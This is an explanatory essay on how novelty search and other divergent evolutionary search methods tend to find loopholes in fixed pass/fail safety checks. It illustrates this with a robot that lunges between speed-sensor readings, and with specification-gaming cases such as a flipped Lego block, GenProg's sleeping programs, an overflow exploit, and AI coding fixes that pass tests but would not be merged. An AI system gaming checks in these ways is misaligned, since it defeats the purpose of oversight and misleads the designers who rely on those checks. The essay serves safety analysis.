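# How search that rewards difference finds loopholes in fixed safety thresholds

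## Divergent search, threshold checks and what counts as a loophole

Divergent search is a family of computer search methods that reward a candidate solution for being unlike those already found. A designer may add a threshold check, which is a fixed, hand-written pass/fail test on a measured quantity such as a robot's speed, to reject candidates that look unsafe or useless. The claim at issue is that the two work against each other, because a search that rewards difference will, by its nature, tend to find candidates that pass the check but defeat its purpose. No single work seems to make the whole argument, and its parts come mainly from research on AI safety and from evolutionary computation, which develops programs and designs by a process modelled on natural selection.

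### Directed and divergent search

An evolutionary algorithm repeats a cycle of replication, variation and selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that copies a candidate's genome (the data structure that encodes it), makes random changes to the copy, tests the result, and lets some candidates have offspring. In engineering work, the program usually chooses parents using a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before falling. The program then breeds from the robots that walked farthest, because their offspring may walk farther still.

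In directed search, progress on a fixed score decides which candidates reproduce. Its best-known weakness is deception, which happens when the score rises along a path that never reaches the goal. For example, a maze robot that is scored on how close it ends up to the exit may settle in a dead end beside the exit, because every route out first takes it farther away and lowers its score.

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed dropping the score. Their method, novelty search, rewards a maze robot for running into a different wall from its predecessors, whether or not that wall is nearer the exit. Once robots have run into all the easy walls, they can only do something new by not hitting a wall straight away, so they get better at moving through the maze although nothing in the algorithm rewards that. In the experiments,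 novelty search reached the exit in significantly fewer evaluations than the directed version, which almost always failed on harder mazes. These results are a large part of why people use divergent search. *Quality Diversity* (2016), a later paper from the same research group, describes ordinary optimisation as converging on a single best answer and divergent search as moving away from places it has already visited.

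### The novelty score, the archive and MAP-Elites

The search measures novelty in a behaviour space, the set of possible values for one or more outcomes that the designer chooses to record, such as where the robot comes to rest. Huge numbers of genomes lead to the same resting place, and the search treats them all as one behaviour. Lehman and Stanley argue that this keeps the method from becoming a blind search through every possible genome. It also means that two robots that stop on the same spot count as identical, even if one of them knocked somebody over on the way.

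Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define the novelty of a candidate *x* as its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours in behaviour space:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest and so on. The designer chooses the distance measure to suit the problem and finds a workable *k* by experiment. Take four robots in a corridor, with the stopping point as the behaviour and *k* = 2:

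| Robot stops at | Two nearest neighbours | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 m and 4 m | (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 |
| 2 m | 1 m and 4 m | (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 |
| 4 m | 2 m and 1 m | (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 |
| 10 m | 4 m and 2 m | (6 + 8) / 2 = 7 |

Novelty search ranks the 10-metre robot first, even if the designer wanted robots to stop at the 3-metre mark and a fitness function measuring closeness to that mark would rank it last. If the 10-metre robot then has two offspring that stop at 9 and 11 metres, its own score drops from 7 to 1, the lowest of the six, and the robot at 4 metres takes the lead with 2.5. A behaviour's score depends on which other behaviours have been found so far, so the selection pressure keeps shifting towards sparsely populated parts of the space.

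The archive is a permanent record of behaviours whose novelty exceeded a set minimum when they first appeared. With a minimum of 5, only the 10-metre robot in the table would get in. The novelty score counts neighbours in the archive as well as in the current generation, so an archived behaviour can still lower the scores of similar behaviours in later generations.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which does not use distances. It divides behaviour space into cells and keeps the highest-scoring candidate found for each cell, such as the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. A new candidate takes a cell if it outscores the current one or if the cell is empty. Because a candidate that reaches an empty cell is kept however badly it performs, MAP-Elites also rewards difference, but in an all-or-nothing way.

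These methods are in use today, and language models now write the variations. *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, describes methods like MAP-Elites as a core component of modern systems that use language models to guide evolution, including Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives its language-model agents a MAP-Elites grid that has ten bins along each axis and keeps the fittest program so far in each cell.

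### The passing set, the intended set and the gap

A threshold check can be applied at several points in such a system. If a candidate must pass the check before it can reproduce or stay in the archive, the check is a minimal criterion. According to *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), minimal criteria lead to more open-ended results when they apply to both agents and their environments. Wherever the check is applied, the candidates it accepts form the passing set. The intended set contains all the candidates that the designer would accept after inspecting them fully. The gap consists of the candidates that are in the passing set but not in the intended set, and each of them is a loophole.

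Suppose a designer is evolving robots to walk around a building full of people. Watching every robot would take too long, so she writes a rule. A sensor reads the robot's speed once a second for ten seconds, and no reading may exceed 1 metre per second. A robot that walks at a steady 0.8 passes, and she would be happy with it. A robot that runs at a steady 2 fails every reading. A third robot moves at 0.5 whenever the sensor takes a reading, speeds up evenly to 2.5 by the midpoint between readings, and slows to 0.5 in time for the next one. Every reading is 0.5, so it passes, even though she would never let it near people. It averages 1.5 metres per second and covers 15 metres in the ten seconds, while a robot that kept to the limit throughout could cover at most 10.

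The lunging robot can exploit the gap between sensor readings without any representation of what a sensor is. Random changes to a genome could produce a gait that happens to lunge once a second, between readings.

The gap exists before any search begins, because it depends only on the rule and what the designer wanted from it. Measuring it is laborious because someone has to inspect candidates that have already passed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from open-source projects that uses automated tests to decide whether a proposed fix is correct. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 fixes written by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment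 for inconsistency in their own verdicts.

The gap is wide, but much of it comes from minor faults. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes ranged from untidy code to damage elsewhere in the program to failure to solve the reported problem, and only the more serious of these resemble cases where a rule is met but its purpose is not. The agents, which date from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt each and could not respond to comments. They also weren't rewarded for novelty, so the figure shows how loose a respectable check can be, but not how divergent search behaves around it. The adjustment reflects the maintainers' reviews of human-written fixes that their projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of these, so the boundary of the intended set is unclear even to the people who set the standard.

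### Specification gaming

This kind of failure is commonly called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top, instead of doing the harder task of picking up the block and placing it.

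The Lego reward was a score with no pass mark. Specification gaming covers both scores and pass/fail rules, and it overlaps with the nearest unblocked strategy, the allowed option most similar to a forbidden one. The collection by Lehman and colleagues includes a case much closer to the speed rule. It involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. In one project, the experimenters capped the processor time a program could use so that none would monopolize the machine. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which did nothing useful but stayed under the cap because a sleeping program performs no computation. However, GenProg was a directed search, with the number of tests passed as its fitness function. A search can therefore find loopholes in a threshold without a reward for novelty, and any argument that divergent search is worse has to show that this reward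 adds to the problem.

### False rejections, bugs and welcome surprises

A check can also fail by rejecting a candidate that belongs in the intended set. For example, a robot might trip, catch itself with one quick step, and be rejected for a single reading of 1.1, even though the designer would have accepted it if she had been watching. With this false rejection, she loses a good design, but no one is put in danger.

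False rejections can be common, though estimates vary widely. METR had maintainers review a small sample of fixes that had failed the tests, and they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems in the same benchmark, at least 59.4% of which had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit focused on problems that models often failed, where bad tests are probably more common, but even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be affected.

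The same set of checks can reject good work and accept bad work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark are broken. Some have tests so strict that they fail correct work, and others have tests so thin that incomplete fixes pass. Similarly, lowering the speed rule's limit from 1 metre per second to 0.6 would reject the ambling robot and still pass the lunging one.

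Bugs in the measuring code are harder to keep separate. Suppose the sensor's software stores speed in centimetres per second as an eight-bit number, which returns to 0 after 255. A robot running at a steady 260 centimetres per second would be recorded as moving at 4, and would pass. Lehman and colleagues also describe a very similar case from a 1997 project on aircraft braking systems. Evolved controllers produced forces so large that the number overflowed to zero, and the simulator gave them a perfect score for a gentle landing.

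The running robot and the lunging robot both pass the check as implemented. If the software were repaired, the running robot would fail, but the lunging robot would pass even with a flawless sensor. Lehman and colleagues classify the two kinds of case separately. Krakovna and colleagues count both as specification gaming, because they consider the underlying fault in a simulator exploit to be the designer's false assumption about the simulator. That is reasonable for their purposes, but a narrower definition that excludes software faults gives a better test of the claim about divergent search, because if every loophole came from faulty code, careful programming would be enough to fix them all.

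Some candidates surprise the designer and please her. These belong to the intended set, which includes whatever she would accept once she saw it, whether or not she foresaw it. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, digital organisms gained fitness by following a trail of nutrients and lost some by stepping off it. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the experimenters expected even the best organism to take one step too many. In one run, an organism evolved that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end.

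The paper classes the step counter as a legitimate solution. An experimenter who wanted organisms that could follow any trail might have called it a cheat, since a fixed count works only on a trail of that length. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to tell the two kinds of novelty apart. Whether a candidate lies in the gap therefore depends on the designer's purpose, so any count of loopholes does too.

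### The ideal objective and the explicit incentives

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) draws a distinction that separates the speed rule from what the designer wants. The ideal objective is what the experimenter has in mind, including the implicit wish that nobody comes to harm. The explicit incentives are what the experimenter builds into the algorithm to drive the search.

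Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that safety problems may be more challenging in open-ended search, their term for search that aims at continual innovation, than in directed search. In directed search, the incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will produce good results. They illustrate this with biological evolution, treated as if its purpose had been to produce intelligence. The only incentives were survival and reproduction, which on their face have little to do with intelligence. They argue that this indirectness is harder to control, but they offer no experiment to support the argument and say that the field is too young for confident recommendations.

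By inference, a threshold check is one of the explicit incentives. It is code that helps decide which candidates reproduce, just as the novelty score does, while the safety it stands for remains part of the ideal objective, outside the algorithm. In a novelty search with the speed rule as its minimal criterion, selection favours robots that stop somewhere new, provided they are moving at no more than 1 metre per second whenever the sensor takes a reading. The lunging robot, which comes to rest 15 metres down the corridor, meets both conditions.

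## How a minimal criterion works inside a search for novelty

Researchers added the minimal criterion to novelty search to save effort, not for safety. As Soros, Cheney and Stanley recount in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), plain novelty search did well in enclosed mazes, where a robot can end up in only so many places. It did poorly when robots could leave the maze, because the ground outside offered endless new places to stop. Each one counted as novel, so robots could keep finding new ones without learning anything about the maze.

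Lehman and Stanley's remedy was minimal criteria novelty search, described in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). A candidate competes on novelty only after it has shown some basic competence, such as finishing its run inside the maze.

### Pass first, then compare

The method adds one step to ordinary novelty search. After the program runs a candidate and records its behaviour, it applies the criterion before computing any distances. If the candidate fails, it gets a novelty score of zero and a dummy behaviour in place of its real one. If it passes, the program computes its average distance to its nearest neighbours as usual. Selection then ranks the passing candidates by novelty alone.

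We can add the speed rule, with its limit of 1 metre per second, to the earlier example of the four corridor robots, again with *k* = 2. We assume that the dummy behaviour does not count as any robot's neighbour.

| Robot stops at | Highest speed reading | Result | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.2 | pass | 2 |
| 2 m | 0.3 | pass | 1.5 |
| 4 m | 0.98 | pass | 2.5 |
| 10 m | 1.4 | fail | 0 |

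Without the rule, the 10-metre robot came first with a score of 7. With the rule, the 4-metre robot comes first, even though it was the closest to breaking the limit of the three that passed. The rule uses the readings only to exclude robots that break the limit, so they have no influence on which of the remaining robots comes first.

If no candidate in the first generation meets the minimal criterion, every score is zero and the search has nothing to select on. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, describe the search as effectively random until something passes. Suppose blind variation produces one passing genome in 100,000. A run of 500,000 evaluations would then use about a fifth of them, on average, before selection could begin. Experimenters usually avoid this by starting from a seed, a genome they have already evolved to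 meet the criterion, and all later candidates descend from it. A designer can inspect the single seed closely, but this tells her little about what its descendants will do a hundred thousand evaluations later.

### Many ways to meet the same condition

Lehman and Stanley also defended the method on biological grounds, arguing that the usual picture of evolution as driven entirely by pressure for higher fitness does not capture how complex organisms arise. Every successful organism meets the same minimal criteria by surviving and reproducing. An oak does this very differently from a bacterium, and neither is a step towards the other. On this view, evolution discovers many ways of doing the same thing. Natural evolution does not specifically reward novelty, so an algorithm that rewards new ways of meeting a fixed condition is an accelerated model of it.

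Soros and colleagues compare evolution, viewed as a search for novelty under a fixed condition, to a tinkerer who keeps finding new ways to do the same thing. If the condition is a safety check, the designer might have wanted to forbid some of those new ways of meeting it. Lehman and Stanley see the variety as the whole benefit. Their argument gives no reason to expect the search to avoid the unwanted ways, because it treats every way of meeting the condition as equally good.

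### The two maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley compared minimal criteria novelty search with plain novelty search and with a directed search that used a fitness function, on two maze tasks. To meet the criterion, a robot had to end inside the maze in one task and reach the first point on its route in the other. On both tasks, minimal criteria novelty search evolved solutions more consistently than the other two methods. Gomes and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Kirkpatrick that found similar results on a different task, in which candidates evolved in competition with one another.

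These results are good evidence that a criterion can focus a search, but much weaker evidence that one can protect people, because the criteria were easy to write. Lehman and Stanley wanted robots to spend their time in the maze, and a robot's final position measures that almost directly. The match is imperfect, since a robot could leave the maze, return before the end of the run, and still pass, but that would waste only a little computing time. A safety check usually has to stand in for something much harder to measure than position, and a wrong acceptance can do far more harm.

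The authors warned that choosing a minimal criterion takes as much care as designing a fitness function. Gomes and colleagues list among the drawbacks that the choice requires knowledge of the task, because a criterion that restricts the search too much can exclude some kinds of solution. A very stringent criterion also makes it hard to mutate a passing candidate without making it fail, so the search wastes many evaluations. Their own variant starts with a lenient criterion and gradually tightens it. All the drawbacks they list come from a criterion that rejects too much, and none from one that accepts the wrong candidates. That makes sense for a tool meant to shrink the search space, but it means this early work offers little guidance on the failure that matters most for safety.

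### How strict to make it

Soros, Cheney and Stanley tested the effects of varying how strict a minimal criterion is in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. Each creature has an evolved body pattern and neural network, and the network steers it by sight and by compass. To reproduce, a creature must move to a suitable spot and "plant" itself there. The program sorts the pixels of its body and of the ground at that spot into eight colours and compares the proportions. If they match closely enough, the creature becomes a permanent part of the scenery and has offspring; otherwise, the program removes it.

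Chromaria has no fitness function or novelty score. Every creature that meets the minimal criterion joins a queue of up to 100 parents and gets a turn to reproduce, so any variety that develops comes from mutation, the criterion and the changing ground. Chromaria therefore isolates the criterion's effect better than a maze experiment would, but it doesn't show how the criterion's strictness interacts with an explicit reward for difference.

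The researchers ran the world 50 times from the same seed, for 350,000 reproductions each time, and changed only the criterion. To measure variety, they sorted the creatures into 216 bins by body colour. They counted how many bins a run filled in total and how many separate groups the filled bins formed at any one time.

| Colour match required | Runs | Bins filled over a run (of 216) | Separate groups at one time |
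|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.34 |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.59 |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | 12.16 |

With the strictest setting, evolution hardly moved away from the magenta and blue of the seed. The middle setting produced steady change that still looked orderly, and the 75% setting produced the widest range of behaviour. Without any criterion, the world was chaotic at first and then stopped changing. Creatures no longer had to plant to reproduce, so the population gradually lost the ability, and many began crashing into walls. Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a criterion, and that it stagnates if the criterion is very strict or absent.

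A designer who wants variety and safety from the same check therefore faces a conflict. Lowering the required match from 95% to 87.5% more than tripled the number of bins that a run filled, which is a strong reason to loosen the check, but a designer concerned about safety would normally want to tighten it. This is an inference from three thresholds in one artificial world, Chromaria, and the best setting there is no guide to the best setting elsewhere.

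In the study, offspring started life on top of their parents, where the ground already matched the family colours. A newborn could therefore plant at once and have a good chance of passing without moving. The experimenters prevented this by voiding any attempt in a creature's first 25 time steps. The colour check alone could not have prevented it, because it compared colours at a spot regardless of how the creature got there.

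In the runs with the middle setting, colour became a less reliable guide as the ground filled with more complicated patterns, and some creatures stopped using it. They moved in a smooth arc and planted when their compass showed a certain heading. Soros and colleagues report this as a natural response to a noisy signal, and nobody had forbidden it. But if a designer had written the rule to get creatures that navigate by colour, some creatures would have passed without doing so.

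Pass rates are also a poor guide to how demanding a criterion is. In every condition that had a criterion, the share of creatures that planted successfully rose steadily and roughly doubled by the end. Soros and colleagues note that a criterion can be very strict even when much of the population meets it, because the population descends from creatures that passed. The same reasoning should apply to a safety check. If 90% of late candidates pass, the check may be loose, or the search may have become good at passing it, and the pass rate alone is not enough to tell which.

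*Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) supports the conclusion that the criterion matters, in a very different system. Its simulated predators and prey had no explicit selection mechanism, and open-ended evolution depended on an explicit behavioural criterion for reproduction. The predators clearly adapted. The prey, which reproduced if they happened to be near a predator when it died, showed no clear sign of adapting, and the paper suggests this reproduction rule as one possible explanation. If that is right, a population adapts to the behaviour a criterion requires, and a criterion that creatures can meet by luck causes little adaptation.

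### Two populations that test each other

If the criterion and the maze are both fixed, a search will eventually run out of interesting ways to pass. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolve a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that try to solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The algorithm has no archive and does not describe or compare behaviours, yet a single run produced a broad range of mazes and of successful routes through them.

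The result shows that a search can diverge without an explicit reward for difference. Mutation keeps producing variants, and any that meet the criterion survive to be mutated again. The threshold is fixed only in its wording, because the mazes it refers to change. A network could in principle keep passing by solving the easiest maze still in the population, however hard the others had become.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out two limitations. Once a network has solved a maze, nothing pushes it to solve that maze better, so the search spreads into new niches without mastering them. The algorithm also throws away any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn to solve it with a little practice, so harder mazes can appear only by drift.

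### POET's band of acceptable difficulty

POET, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues built in response, pairs each environment with an agent and trains the agent in it. In their experiments, each environment was an obstacle course with gaps, stumps and rough ground, and each agent was a neural network that controlled a two-legged walker. The walker earned points for moving forward, lost a few for tilting its body or straining its motors, and lost 100 for falling. It solved a course if it reached the far end with at least 230 points.

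The minimal criterion applies to the courses. A course may have offspring once its agent scores 200 or more. The program then creates up to 512 mutated courses and gives each one a copy of its parent's agent. If the copied agent scores between 50 and 300, the new course passes. A course counts as too hard for the current agents if the score is below 50, and too easy if it is above 300.

The program then ranks the passing courses by novelty, measured as the average distance from their five nearest neighbours among current and archived courses. It also tries out agents from other courses on each new course and applies the criterion again, in case one of them shows the course to be too easy. It admits new courses up to a limit and removes the oldest ones if the population grows too large. In the paper's account of the experiments, however, courses with lower scores get priority when too many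 pass. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes the original algorithm as adding only the most novel of the courses that pass.

The original POET measures how novel a course is by comparing its parameters, such as gap width and stump height, with those of other courses. *Enhanced POET* instead compares how the agents rank on each course, and two courses count as different if the agents rank differently on them. A walker that holds one leg in the air, for example, wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but it may come first on a course full of high stumps. This change brings novelty closer to meaning "a new kind of challenge" and keeps the idea of a band of acceptable difficulty.

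The limits of 50 and 300 look sensible compared with other scores that Wang and colleagues report. When they trained agents from scratch on five difficult courses that POET had invented, the best scores on the courses ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, below the lower limit. The agents had learned to walk up to an obstacle and freeze, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. On flat ground, an agent that shuffled along without fully standing up scored 309 and one that walked upright scored 349, both above the upper limit.

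The band is meant to pick out courses from which an agent can learn, but a score is only a proxy for that. A course might be flat for two-thirds of its length and then have a gap too wide for any walker to cross. An agent that would earn 309 on flat ground collects about 206 points before the gap, loses 100 when it falls in, and finishes with about 106. The course passes comfortably, though no amount of training will solve it. In POET this would do little harm, because the course would stay in the population only until newer ones pushed it out, and it could not reproduce unless its agent reached 200. But adding an upper limit to a check doesn't solve the basic problem, since a candidate can still land in the middle of the accepted range for the wrong reason.

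### What counts after the check

All these methods treat the criterion as pass or fail. Minimal criteria novelty search gives no credit for passing comfortably, and in the table above the robot with a top reading of 0.98 outranks the robots at 0.2 and 0.3. In Chromaria, a creature that barely matches the ground reproduces just as a perfect match does. Brant and Stanley's networks gain nothing by solving a maze more elegantly. In POET, agents keep improving their scores after solving a course, but the courses get no extra credit for being well inside the band.

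Candidates also get no credit for serving the purpose of the check. Once the steady walker and the lunging robot have both passed the speed rule, their ranking depends only on where they stop. In a directed search, a designer could include some of what she cares about in the score, so that passing candidates that did better on it would rank higher. In a novelty search, she can do this only through her choice of which behaviours to record.

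Mutation does create some indirect pressure towards a safe margin. Suppose each offspring's top reading differs from its parent's by up to 0.3 in either direction, with every value equally likely. A steady walker at 0.8 would lose one in six of its offspring to the speed limit, while one at 0.5 would lose none. Over many generations, lineages that keep well clear of the limit should leave more descendants, which may partly explain why planting success rose in Chromaria.

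But a lineage benefits from the margin between its sensor readings and the limit, even if its actual movement is unsafe. The lunging robot's readings are all 0.5, so it has more margin than the walker that doesn't lunge, which reads 0.8. Its weakness is that a mutation that altered its rhythm would let the sensor take a reading mid-lunge. Which of the two leaves more passing offspring depends on whether mutations tend to change speed or timing, not on the danger to people in the building.

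## Why rewarding difference would lead a search into the gap

The lunging robot passes the speed rule and stops somewhere new, so a novelty search would favour it. Getting from that one robot to a general claim about divergent search takes four premises:

1. The check leaves a gap, because it accepts some candidates that the designer would reject.
2. Candidates in the gap behave differently from ordinary passing candidates, in ways that the search records.
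3. The search rewards that difference and does not penalise a candidate for being in the gap.
4. The search can reach those candidates by varying the ones it already has.

If all four premises hold, a divergent search should tend to find more loopholes than a generator that produces passing candidates without a reward for difference. Any of the premises can fail while the others hold.

### The check leaves a gap

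In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use "hacks", their name for the gap, to mean wrong answers that an automated check accepts. Training changes how often a model produces hacks, but not which answers are hacks.

Novelty is another reason to expect trouble. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition under which a system produces novelty if an observer who stops learning at some moment will always find some later outputs harder to predict than earlier ones. They conclude that judging outputs safe at one stage gives little evidence about the more novel ones that follow. We infer that a hand-written rule resembles an observer who has stopped learning. Our designer settled on one speed reading per second because the robots she had seen walked steadily, and for those robots ten readings are plenty.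 The further the search moves from them, the less she can learn from the same readings. Sheth and colleagues argue from definitions and a few reported incidents, and they do not measure how fast a check becomes less reliable.

Some checks, such as the rule that a maze robot must end its run inside the maze, leave almost no gap. The premise is strongest for rules that rely on samples or on a proxy for something impractical to measure, as safety rules often do.

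### Loopholes have to look different

In the corridor, no robot that keeps to the speed limit can get past the 10-metre mark in the time allowed, so every candidate that gets past it and still passes the safety check uses a loophole.

Suppose the archive already holds a behaviour at every metre up to 10, and *k* = 2. A well-behaved robot that stops at 4.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours and scores 0.5. The lunging robot, at 15 metres, is 5 and 6 metres from its nearest neighbours and scores 5.5, eleven times as much. A robot whose speed is still 0.5 metres per second at every reading but peaks at 3.5 between readings would cover 20 metres, and would score 7.5 even with the 15-metre robot in the archive. Once the well-behaved part of the corridor is full, the search rewards faster and faster lunges.

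The same should happen wherever a rule limits what a candidate can achieve and the search records that achievement. If the designer instead defined behaviour as the direction the robot faces at the end of its run, a lunging robot facing north would count as identical to a steady one facing north. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, give final orientation as an example of a poor behaviour measure for a maze, because a robot could produce every value by turning on the spot.

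Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, measured how much damage a poor measure can do. In one of their tasks, the genome was a point on a 100-by-100 grid. The search started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one, and each mutation moved the point by up to three squares in each direction. They then "folded" the grid in two different ways, so that pairs of points counted as the same behaviour:

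| Behaviour measure | Points that count as the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No fold | None | 63,440 evaluations on average |
| Fold along the line from start to goal | Points with equal prospects of reaching the goal | 27,427 evaluations on average |
| Fold along the other diagonal | Points near the start and points near the goal | Only 6 of 70 runs reached the goal within 2 million evaluations |

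Both folds shrink the behaviour space by the same amount, but the bad one gives the goal the same recorded behaviour as the starting point, so a candidate that reaches the goal gets no reward for it. Another test overlaid a coarser grid and treated all points in a block as one behaviour. When the blocks became larger than the mutations, the search slowed sharply because it was searching at random within each block.

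The most serious objection to this argument is that loopholes may share their recorded behaviours with ordinary candidates, in which case a reward for difference does not steer the search towards them. But this is hard to rely on as a safeguard. To hide the gap from the novelty score, a designer would need to know which loopholes exist and which behaviours they share with good candidates. She also has reasons to record the outcomes she cares about, since the search is of little use otherwise. In the corridor, distance travelled is the natural outcome to record, and it also gives the lunging robot its high score.

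### What the score rewards

In minimal criteria novelty search, passing candidates compete on novelty alone, so the premise that rewarding difference leads a search into the gap follows almost directly from the algorithm. *Density Descent for Diversity Optimization* (2023) proves that if *k*, the number of nearest neighbours used to score novelty, is large enough to include every stored behaviour, novelty search is a special case of a method that moves towards regions where the estimated density of past candidates is low.

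The search rewards a loophole for being different, not for cheating. An intended behaviour in an equally empty region gets the same reward, and a loophole loses its value once the archive holds a few like it.

Many systems also combine novelty with a fitness score. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) does so because novelty alone can perform poorly in large behaviour spaces. A fitness score that measures what the check does not measure would push candidates out of the gap, but one that measures distance covered would push them into it, because the lunging robot travels farther than every robot that stays within the limit.

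A search has to run a candidate before it can reject it, however it scores candidates. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for this problem, in which a novelty search must discover as many different policies as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. Plain novelty search cannot do this. With physical robots, the harm would happen during the test run, before the search selects which candidates to keep.

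### Getting there by mutation

Rewarding a search for reaching an empty region doesn't give it a way to get there. Kistemaker and Whiteson point out that novelty search cannot generate novel behaviours systematically and can only breed from whatever turns out to be new.

The lunging robot could evolve from one that walks steadily at 0.8 metres per second. Mutations might first give the walker a slight rhythm, so that its speed varies between 0.5 and 0.9. It would still pass the check whenever the sensor took its readings, because it would never exceed the limit of 1. Its rhythm could therefore drift over the generations until its slow moments coincided with the readings. After that, its peak speed could rise past the limit without changing any reading. Every ancestor would pass the check, and the early ones would be safe.

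Novelty search may have no route to some loopholes. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that it can fail where solutions are fragile, as in two-legged walking or mazes with narrow corridors, because most mutants crash before they get anywhere new. A loophole that works only when several features are exactly right would be fragile in the same way.

The search can also fail when the behaviour space is large, as it did when robots could leave the maze. When Kistemaker and Whiteson added three irrelevant points to the recorded behaviour in their grid task, 29 of 70 runs failed to find the goal.

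In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) ran a simplified novelty search 50 times in an unbounded five-dimensional space, for 500 generations each time. The archive kept growing, but eventually new entries only filled in the spaces between old ones. This shows that an archive can keep growing after the search has stopped spreading, though the result may not carry over to a typical maze experiment because Wiegand measured distances between genomes and used very small populations.

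Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, found a similar loss in higher dimensions. They built archives from random points, keeping a point only if it was far enough from all the others. In six dimensions, their archive had a packing density of about 0.005, while the tightest possible packing has a density of 0.37.

### Uniform sampling of behaviour space

*Novelty search* (Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, 2019) provides the most useful theoretical result for the argument. The paper claims that novelty search asymptotically behaves like uniform random search in behaviour space, so that after long enough, every reachable behaviour would be about as likely to turn up as any other. This would be remarkable because the algorithm cannot sample behaviours directly. It chooses genomes, which have a complicated relationship to behaviours. The paper describes a model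 of the process and reports checking its consistency on a classical novelty search experiment.

Doncieux and colleagues (2020) describe how rewarding difference keeps a population moving. Once selection has moved on from a crowded region and filled the emptier ones, the crowded region becomes comparatively novel again. The density never evens out completely, so the population keeps moving. This requires that the reachable space has boundaries, that the record of past behaviours keeps changing, and that mutation can carry offspring from one region to another.

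They tested the idea on a simple mathematical function, a hard maze and a robotic arm that pushes a ball around an arena. In the maze and the arena they divided the space of final positions into 2,500 cells. At intervals they produced 5,000 extra offspring from each genome they examined and took two measurements:

- **Reachability** is the number of cells that at least one offspring reached, divided by the total number of cells.
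- **Uniformity** is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the offspring's actual spread over the reached cells and a perfectly even one.

Over 1,000 generations, novelty search kept coverage high and even. Selecting parents by fitness or at random generally gave lower and less even coverage, although even random selection eventually reached everything on the simple function. When the researchers restarted the population and froze the record of past behaviours, coverage stayed low, which supports their proposed mechanism.

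This experiment tests something slightly different from the 2019 claim. It measures where a population's offspring could land, and offspring can be spread evenly over the cells they reach and still miss others entirely. Some cells in the maze were unreachable for any robot.

Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, show how much novelty search depends on its archive. Their behaviour space was a long spiral. Straight-line distance misjudges novelty there, because points on neighbouring turns are close together but far apart along the curve. In some versions, mutation also tended to move offspring outwards. Without an archive, the search covered the whole spiral only when the researchers both measured distance along the curve and removed mutation's outward bias. With that bias, it got stuck near the outer edge.

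An unlimited archive made the corrections unnecessary. The search first moved outwards, then, once the outer turns were crowded, worked back towards the centre in smaller and smaller swings. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 entries failed, and reliable success required more than 1,000 entries. *BR-NS* (2021) also warns that a badly chosen size limit can make a search cycle through old behaviours without reaching new ones.

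In Wiegand's account, by contrast, the archive as a whole moves towards an evenly spaced net of points over the long run, and the individual candidates are only parts of it. For finding loopholes in a small, bounded space, the difference hardly matters, because both accounts predict even coverage. A search that forms a net might find loopholes faster, since it repeats itself less, and Bowman and Grindrod say that methods with an archive should be able to do better than uniform random search.

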